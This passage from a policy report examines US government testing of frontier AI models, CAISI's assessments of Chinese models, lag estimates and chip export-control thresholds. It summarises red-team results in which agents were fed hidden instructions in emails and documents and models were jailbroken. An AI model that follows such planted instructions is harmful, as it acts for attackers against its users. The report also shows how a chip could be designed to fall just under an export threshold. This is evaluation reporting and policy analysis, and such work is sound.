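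Londono (2026) welcomed this move towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

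A large American developer may therefore deal with CAISI under its testing agreement, with the NSA and other agencies under the framework, and with private auditors under the accord. All three arrangements are voluntary, and the public can't tell how much the tests overlap.

### The dispute over voluntary access

The case for voluntary testing rests largely on speed and cooperation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers could share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, giving the government time to identify threats and coordinate a response. This would need no new law. A willing company may also provide help that is difficult to compel, such as a working model without safeguards and an engineer who can explain a strange result. The institute also argues that a regulatory choke point, even one created with good intentions, will eventually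 become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

The obvious drawback is that CAISI depends on the companies it tests. Companies choose whether to sign agreements, so CAISI has a reason not to embarrass a developer whose next model it wants to test early. No public evidence shows that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, but it has published so little about American models that outsiders could hardly tell if it had. CAISI also cannot stop a release. When the May agreements came out, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking launches, though their reviews could influence how and when models reached the public.

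Other critics worry about nearly the opposite, that the process is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The company released the model broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given its approval.

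The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both read these events as a licensing system in practice, although the first think tank leans right and the second left. The Center for American Progress article, by Adam Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It adds that an administration could secretly favour a political ally when choosing trusted partners, or hold back a model to help a competitor. These abuses are hypothetical, and OpenAI might have agreed to a 13-day delay anyway, but secret criteria would make them hard to discover.

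A Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have required preclearance without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. This gives some protection to a company that is willing to sue, but less to one that wants government contracts or expects to need officials' goodwill for its next launch.

Both complaints can be true. CAISI is too weak to stop a dangerous release, while other parts of the government have shown they can delay or reverse one. The government has published no rule linking test results to specific actions, and more testing wouldn't solve this problem. A company needs to know the consequences of a bad result before it submits a model, and the public needs a way to check that officials treat companies alike.

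Proposals to fix this differ mainly in how much compulsion they involve. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the June order has already begun to build a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which is what a mandatory system would need most.

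The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the process voluntary but dividing up the role of the NSA director, who now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would provide independent assessments, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. They depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a company than from the department that funds them.

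### Whether a test has ever changed a model

NIST says that its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but its May announcement gives no example. The clearest public example comes from OpenAI, which reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that cooperation can lead to quick repairs, although CAISI found the flaws after the product's release.

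The events of June 2026 are harder to interpret. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of its two models before they became available again, but this followed an export control order, so it provides little evidence about voluntary testing. The government's request delayed the release of GPT-5.6, but no public record shows which test result, if any, prompted the request, or whether OpenAI altered the model during the delay. To show that a pre-deployment evaluation had made a model safer, CAISI or the developer would need to publish the original finding, the change made in response, and the result of a retest.

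## Assessing AI models from rival countries

CAISI can test most of the leading Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CAISI can download these and run the model on servers it controls, whereas it needs the developer's consent to test an American model before release. However, the tests of Chinese models usually happen after release, when the models are also available to everyone else.

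These assessments cover some or all of four things: what the model can do, how well it resists attack and misuse, how widely people use it, and how far it trails the best American models. CAISI expresses this gap as a lag in months, which is easy to quote but takes some care to interpret.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published its first assessment on 30 September 2025. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The main finding in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

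In December, CAISI (2025) published an assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. Some of the scores for the two companies' models were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 36.7% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.8% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
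| GPQA (science questions) | 79.3% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 86.2% | 93.1% | 91.8% |

The Chinese models were furthest behind in hacking and quite close in science and mathematics. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits most of these scores, but it fits the 14-point gain on CVE-Bench less well.

The security results for DeepSeek were worse than its capability scores. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents using American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. It also reports that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

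CAISI tests censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers agree with. DeepSeek's models repeated the party's narratives four times as often as American models did. When questioned in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The DeepSeek and Kimi scores aren't directly comparable because CAISI added questions between the two reports.

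CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and was 35% cheaper on average. NIST listed adoption among DeepSeek's weaknesses, although the use of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

Downloads are a weak measure of use, because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, but that American companies earned far more from people using their models.

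### DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GLM models and Kimi K3

CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In July it published a longer report on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. These are some of the scores from the two reports, rounded to the nearest point:

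| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | not listed | 63% | 79% |

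CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The report did not cover security or censorship.

The report on GLM-5.2 covered security but not cost, adoption or censorship. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. Overall, it performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

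CAISI tried to hijack agents running GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None worked. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other downloadable models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) as a technical task. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI measured only what a user could get by prompting. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so good results on these tests provide limited reassurance.

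Later in July, UK AISI and the US CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only for its cyber abilities. They warned that their figure for its overall cyber ability was unusually uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. NIST published an assessment of this model too.

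The scores Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3 depend heavily on which part of an attack a benchmark measures. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which involves finding flaws, just ahead of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which involves turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). That agrees with what Z.ai had said about the model.

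### Turning scores into months

CAISI calculates a lag in two steps. It first estimates each model's ability with the same equation of ability and difficulty that it used for GLM-5.2. The results go on a scale like chess players' Elo ratings, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task should be higher by a factor of

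10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in August 2025. The comparison has to be with the first American model at that level. GPT-5.4 mini also scored close to V4 Pro, at 749, but it is a newer, cheaper model that was never near the frontier, and using it would make the lag look much shorter.

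Individual models may be unusually good or bad for their time, so CAISI also draws a trend line for each country. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the typical lag. In the July report, CAISI used only frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1.

Chance variation in V4 Pro's score has little effect on the estimated lag. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April 2026, the American frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month. The 95% interval for V4 Pro's ability was ±28 points, which would change the lag by only about half a month in either direction.

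The method's assumptions matter more. It treats ability as a single quantity, although V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and trailed it by 16 points on PortBench. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, so high school mathematics counted as much as hacking. An official who cares mainly about cyberattacks should prefer the separate cyber estimate that CAISI began publishing in July.

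The method also dates models by their release. If a company finishes a model in March and releases it in June, its apparent lag grows by three months even though its abilities have not changed. American companies also hold models back, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

A lag describes how long ago American models were at China's current level, and China may need more or less time than that to reach America's current level. If the Chinese frontier rose by 40 points a month from V4 Pro's 800, it would take 11.5 months to reach GPT-5.5's 1,260, although CAISI measured V4 Pro as only eight months behind. The two figures match only if both countries progress at the same steady rate.

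### How the lag changes with the test

The UK's AISI made its own estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave them 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, with five attempts at each, and also longer simulated attacks on computer networks. With CAISI's results, this gives eight estimates for two models:

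| Model | Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | at least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
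| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | nearly 7 months |

CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. The two institutes work together closely, but they used different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that CAISI's cyber estimate for this model doesn't depend on an unusual choice of tasks. The larger gap in the simulated attacks may mean Chinese models are weaker at long tasks. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulations and couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

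AISI thought the gap was closing, because it had found lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's overall estimates also fell, from eight months in the spring to six in the summer. But CAISI changed its tests between the two estimates, which might explain part of the fall. The July report does not list ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks. On PortBench, which was in both reports, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

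Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3% for October. These percentages are hard to compare with estimates in months because they depend on how much room a benchmark leaves for stronger models to score higher. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 4% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but 47% lower on PortBench.

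The estimates in months do not agree on the direction either. In September, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) published a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put the lag at 3 to 12 months. In late November, when the percentages suggested that China had nearly caught up, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. The safest conclusion is that the best Chinese models are some months behind, and anyone quoting a more exact figure should also name the test.

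### Criticisms of the assessments

A common complaint is that CAISI tests American and Chinese models in different forms. It uses closed American models through their companies' online services, but downloads the Chinese models' weights and runs them itself. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI asked for the American services' extra safeguards to be turned off when it measured capability, but left them on when it measured safeguards. The Chinese models had no extra safeguards in either test. The safeguard results therefore compare finished American products with Chinese models to which a careful operator might add protection.

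This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the results as a ranking of how responsible the companies are. It matters less for someone deciding whether to run a downloaded model, since the test matches what that person would get. The same caution applies to the 94% and 8% figures in the 2025 report on DeepSeek, because a customer using DeepSeek's own app might have seen different results. CAISI has not changed the practice, but in July it described the configurations and warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, particularly for security.

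Running downloaded weights badly could also make a Chinese model look less capable. CAISI guarded against this by using the developers' recommended settings and reproducing their published scores on one benchmark for V4 Pro and two for GLM-5.2. These checks rule out gross errors on short questions, but not on long tasks, where more depends on the software around the model. AISI acknowledged that it probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly because it had not tried to tune its set-up for them.

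The choice of comparison models has a large effect on cost comparisons. The 2025 claim that DeepSeek was more expensive depended on one American model. For V4 Pro, CAISI explained its selection, which was an improvement. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (a short piece of text), leaving only GPT-5.4 mini. The result favored V4 Pro, but the rule excludes the expensive models that many customers use. AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on tasks that both always solved and found an average cost of $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

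Which of the two models is cheaper can depend on the task. At the prices CAISI used, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, a task with 100,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.24 with V4 Pro and $0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. A task with 10,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $0.37 with V4 Pro and $0.46 with GPT-5.4 mini. Buyers should calculate the cost of their own tasks before relying on either company's reputation for low prices.

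CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison clean but leaves out the money customers spend on failed attempts.

Most of the political framing came from outside the tests. When NIST published the first report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). NIST's headline also stressed the "shortcomings and risks". Ten months later, Lutnick responded to the Kimi K3 results by posting that the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". This was accurate, but it left out that Kimi K3 had just overtaken every other downloadable model on the same tests.

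The censorship test brings politics into the method itself. It is reasonable to ask whether a model repeats the Chinese government's claims, especially for a company that wants to use it in a news service. But CAISI built its questions around that one government's talking points, so they can't show whether American models have a corresponding bias. The 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 omitted this test and were also more even-handed in other ways. The V4 Pro report described DeepSeek's cost advantage. The GLM-5.2 report printed Z.ai's claims next to CAISI's findings and acknowledged that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other downloadable models. Lutnick's post suggests that the department's publicity changed less than the reports did.

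Critics also object that outsiders cannot check test items that CAISI keeps secret. This affected the security tests from the beginning. It became more important for capability tests in 2026, when CAISI introduced PortBench, whose tasks it does not publish, and used a part of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen. Some of V4 Pro's largest gaps were on these two tests.

CAISI has a good reason to keep its benchmarks secret. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that high scores on public benchmarks directly affect Z.ai's share price. These companies' models may look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are on new work. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench. This difference would be expected if DeepSeek had tuned its model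 to the public test, but also if PortBench were simply better at separating strong models.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. It also promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and the method for calculating lags. Outsiders would learn more if CAISI let another institute run the secret tests, or published its per-question results without the questions.

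### What an export-control official can learn

An export-control official can use these assessments to judge how close a rival is in a particular capability. If Chinese developers can already match the American models that a control is meant to keep from them, the control may reduce American companies' sales without denying China much. A short lag in cyber capabilities also leaves defenders little time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which they can use the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

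Speed matters for this purpose, and CAISI's has varied. It took five weeks to publish on Kimi K2 Thinking and one week on Kimi K3, but the faster schedule meant basing the K3 cyber estimate on a single benchmark. According to the translation on 虎嗅网, the Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. That is probably enough time for a few automated tests and a check for obvious security flaws. It isn't enough to estimate the model's lag reliably, and an estimate made that quickly would probably change later.

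A series of assessments can also help an official decide whether it is too early to judge a control. Suppose a country bans the sale of a chip in January. Its rival's developers keep using the chips they already own, and take nine months to train, test and release their next model. The first model to show any effect might appear in October, so a lag measured in June would not show whether the ban worked. The full effect would appear later, once the old chips were too few or too slow.

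The assessments can't establish what caused a lag, because a shortage of either computing power or money could produce the same gap in scores. Chan told Congress that export controls had slowed Chinese developers by making it harder to get large amounts of computing power, and that these companies also had much less money than their American competitors. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

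The reasons the gap is not larger are just as hard to separate. Chan's list includes more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's pattern of results. Chan thinks it can't account for all of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have also published real innovations. These explanations call for different policies. Tighter chip controls would do little about distillation, for example, whereas blocking suspicious accounts might limit it.

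GLM-5.3 shows how a change in the lag could mislead officials about its cause. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training of the base model for GLM-5.2, which the company had released only two months earlier. An official who saw exploit scores double might suspect that Z.ai had obtained many new chips, even though it had not trained a new base model. To find the cause, the official would need evidence that benchmarks don't provide, such as how many chips the company had, where it rented others and what data it trained on.

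## Setting technical thresholds for export controls

Officials who restrict a technology have to describe it precisely enough for exporters to know which products need a licence. "Powerful AI chips" is too vague, because two companies could reasonably disagree about what it covers. Export rules therefore often use technical thresholds, such as a number of operations per second. A threshold is only a proxy for what officials want to limit, which may be a rival's ability to train an advanced model, but it is easier to check.

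### The procedure in section 1758

Congress created a procedure for new technologies in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It applies to "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that several older control lists don't already cover. It works roughly as follows:

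1. **Identification.** The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments look for such technologies in a permanent process under the President, with other agencies "as appropriate". They use public information, intelligence, reviews of foreign investments and advice from BIS's committees.
2. **Three factors.** Officials consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread.
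3. **Comment.** The government gives notice and lets the public respond.
4. **Rule.** The Commerce Department decides how strict the control should be, considering the countries, uses and users involved. It must normally require a licence for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It can publish a regulation or, as an interim measure, inform a particular company that it needs a licence.
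5. **International proposal.** The State Department asks the relevant international groups to adopt the same control. If a group has not done so after three years, US officials may decide whether to continue alone.
6. **Licensing.** Exporters apply, and officials decide each case. The Commerce Department must take account of any threat that the Director of National Intelligence reports.

The law does not require the Commerce Department to demand a licence when an American company contributes technology to an industry group's standard. Without this exception, engineers might need the government's permission to take part in a standards committee with Chinese members.

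### Who supplies the technical advice

Each step except the international proposal and the comment period depends on a technical judgement, and the comment period is partly a way of collecting them. The main sources of advice are:

| Step | Technical judgement | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | How mature the technology is and what an adversary could do with it | BIS's Emerging Technology Division, the Defense, Energy and State departments, intelligence agencies |
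| Foreign development | Whether foreign suppliers can already make something as good | The division, using intelligence and trade data |
| Effect on US research | Whether lost sales and partnerships would slow American work | Companies and researchers, through the advisory committee and public comments |
| Likely effectiveness | Whether a rival could copy, smuggle or do without the technology | The division and intelligence agencies |
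| Rule | What to measure and where to set the threshold | BIS's technical staff, other departments, companies' comments |
| Licensing | Whether the product matches its description and the customer is genuine | The exporter, then BIS and the other departments |

According to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, the division assesses a technology's maturity, American leadership in it, its supply chain and its availability abroad. It works with companies through the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee. Congress wanted the committee that advises on section 1758 to look five or ten years ahead. It also wanted at least half the committee's members to have security clearances so that officials could show them classified evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Defense Department also plays a large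 part in evaluating licence applications.

Companies know more than officials about some of these subjects, particularly what a control would cost them. They also have an interest in where the threshold is set. A chip designer that expects to lose a billion dollars of sales may be right that the loss would reduce its research, but officials need some way to check the claim.

NIST has no formal part in this procedure, and Section 1758 does not mention it. Officials could include NIST among the other "appropriate" agencies, and BIS's division could consult NIST staff as subject experts, but the law doesn't require either. The Commerce Department's 2025 instruction for CAISI to coordinate with BIS was an administrative decision that a later Secretary could drop.

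BIS has made little use of section 1758 for AI. Its list contains 47 controls, 46 of which came from international groups, including 24 on chemicals that the government added on one day in June 2020. The United States imposed only one control alone, on software for training deep convolutional neural networks, a type of AI model common in image analysis, to analyse maps and satellite pictures. BIS introduced it in January 2020 and renewed it twice while the government sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. The other members did not all agree, and the control expired in January 2023. It covered only one type of network, so it might not have applied to a company that used a different type for the same job.

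The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the Commerce Department for its slow progress, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. The department had asked in 2019 and 2020 for comments on what to control but had not produced the lists the commission expected.

BIS issued its January 2026 rule on AI chips under two other sections of the same Act, 1753 and 1754, which give it general powers over exports. Section 1762 allows it to publish a final rule without asking for comments first. This is much faster, but it means BIS didn't have to consider section 1758's three factors or let outsiders challenge its numbers before they took effect.

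### The January 2026 chip rule

Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two thresholds, if the exporter ships them from the United States to users in China or Macau.

One threshold is for total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip calculates:

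TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in the calculation. The TPP must be less than 21,000. The other threshold is for memory bandwidth, the speed at which data can move between the chip and its memory, which must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The manufacturers' specifications for three chips give these results:

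| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 trillion | 20,918 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | Presumed refusal |

A chip's advertised speed can give the wrong TPP. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, which would give a TPP of 31,664, well over the threshold. That speed assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. TPP uses the speed without sparsity, which is half as high. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, which agrees with the figures without sparsity.

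The MI325X qualifies by only 82 points, or 0.4% of the 21,000-point threshold. BIS probably started with the products it was willing to consider and chose round numbers just above them. This is a practical way to write a rule, but it means the threshold doesn't mark a point where chips suddenly become more dangerous.

An exporter of chips below both thresholds must still show that sales to China won't delay American orders, that the buyer has adequate security and that the chips aren't for military use. It must also list certain remote users. The total TPP of a chip model's exports to China and Macau can't exceed half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau.

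An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, but may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fees. It must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of connections to other chips and built-in memory do not exceed the figures in the licence application.

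Measuring a chip against an export-control threshold is close to the traditional work of a standards institute, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave NIST no part in it. The bureau's rule defines the quantities without prescribing a test method or a margin of error. Total processing performance is a theoretical maximum, so a laboratory can't establish it just by timing the chip on a real task, which will nearly always give a lower figure. The laboratory has to find out how many calculating units work, how fast they can run and whether a buyer could switch on units that the manufacturer has disabled.

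The laboratory must have the necessary expertise, but it does not need accreditation from NIST's NVLAP programme or anyone else. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which lets it react quickly to bad work, but only after it has noticed the problem. An accreditor would examine the laboratory's methods before the laboratory approved any shipments.

### Building to the threshold

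Once a threshold is published, companies can design chips to stay within it. BIS's October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its leading chip, the H100, but had slower connections. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the rule. The revised rule measured performance differently and required exporters to notify BIS about certain chips just below the new threshold (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

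The same approach could work with a threshold of 21,000. Suppose a designer takes a chip with the B200's speed, disables 42% of its calculating units and limits its memory bandwidth to 6,400 GB/s. The chip now performs 1,312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

1,312 × 16 = 20,992

Twelve of these chips have a combined TPP of 251,904, almost the same as the 252,000 of seven original chips. The buyer would pay for more electricity and equipment, and the chips would spend more time exchanging data, but a well-funded company could accept these drawbacks.

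Two conditions in the January rule make it harder to design a chip to fit export controls. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. Exports of the chip also can't exceed half its American sales, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. The second condition is stronger because it doesn't depend on an official recognising that a designer has built a chip to fit the rule.

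### How a proxy drifts

TPP can also become a worse guide to a chip's usefulness, even if nobody tries to get around the rule. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of nearly 16,000. Developers used to train most large models with 16-bit numbers. A developer that learns to do most of the training with 8-bit numbers can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chip, but the chip's TPP stays the same.

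How a chip will be used also matters. When a language model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than calculation does. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, or 15% of the H200's, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, or 83% of the H200's. TPP alone therefore greatly understates how useful the H20 is for running models. The January rule's second threshold sensibly addresses this problem.

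No chip threshold can account for better training methods. If a Chinese company learns to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a control that halves its supply of chips will not make its models worse. Officials can detect this only by comparing the chips a country has with the models it produces.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. For years BIS did not treat this as an export, a position it took in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a B200 could therefore rent one in Europe or Southeast Asia.

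BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers on that scale after receiving the chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses videos for social media users, are exempt.

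The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. This requirement has an exception for American-owned companies. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. This is surprising because BIS is the agency responsible for export controls, and other departments often help with such technical rules rather than write them. BIS did not say in the announcement who chose the threshold or provided the technical advice.

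"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

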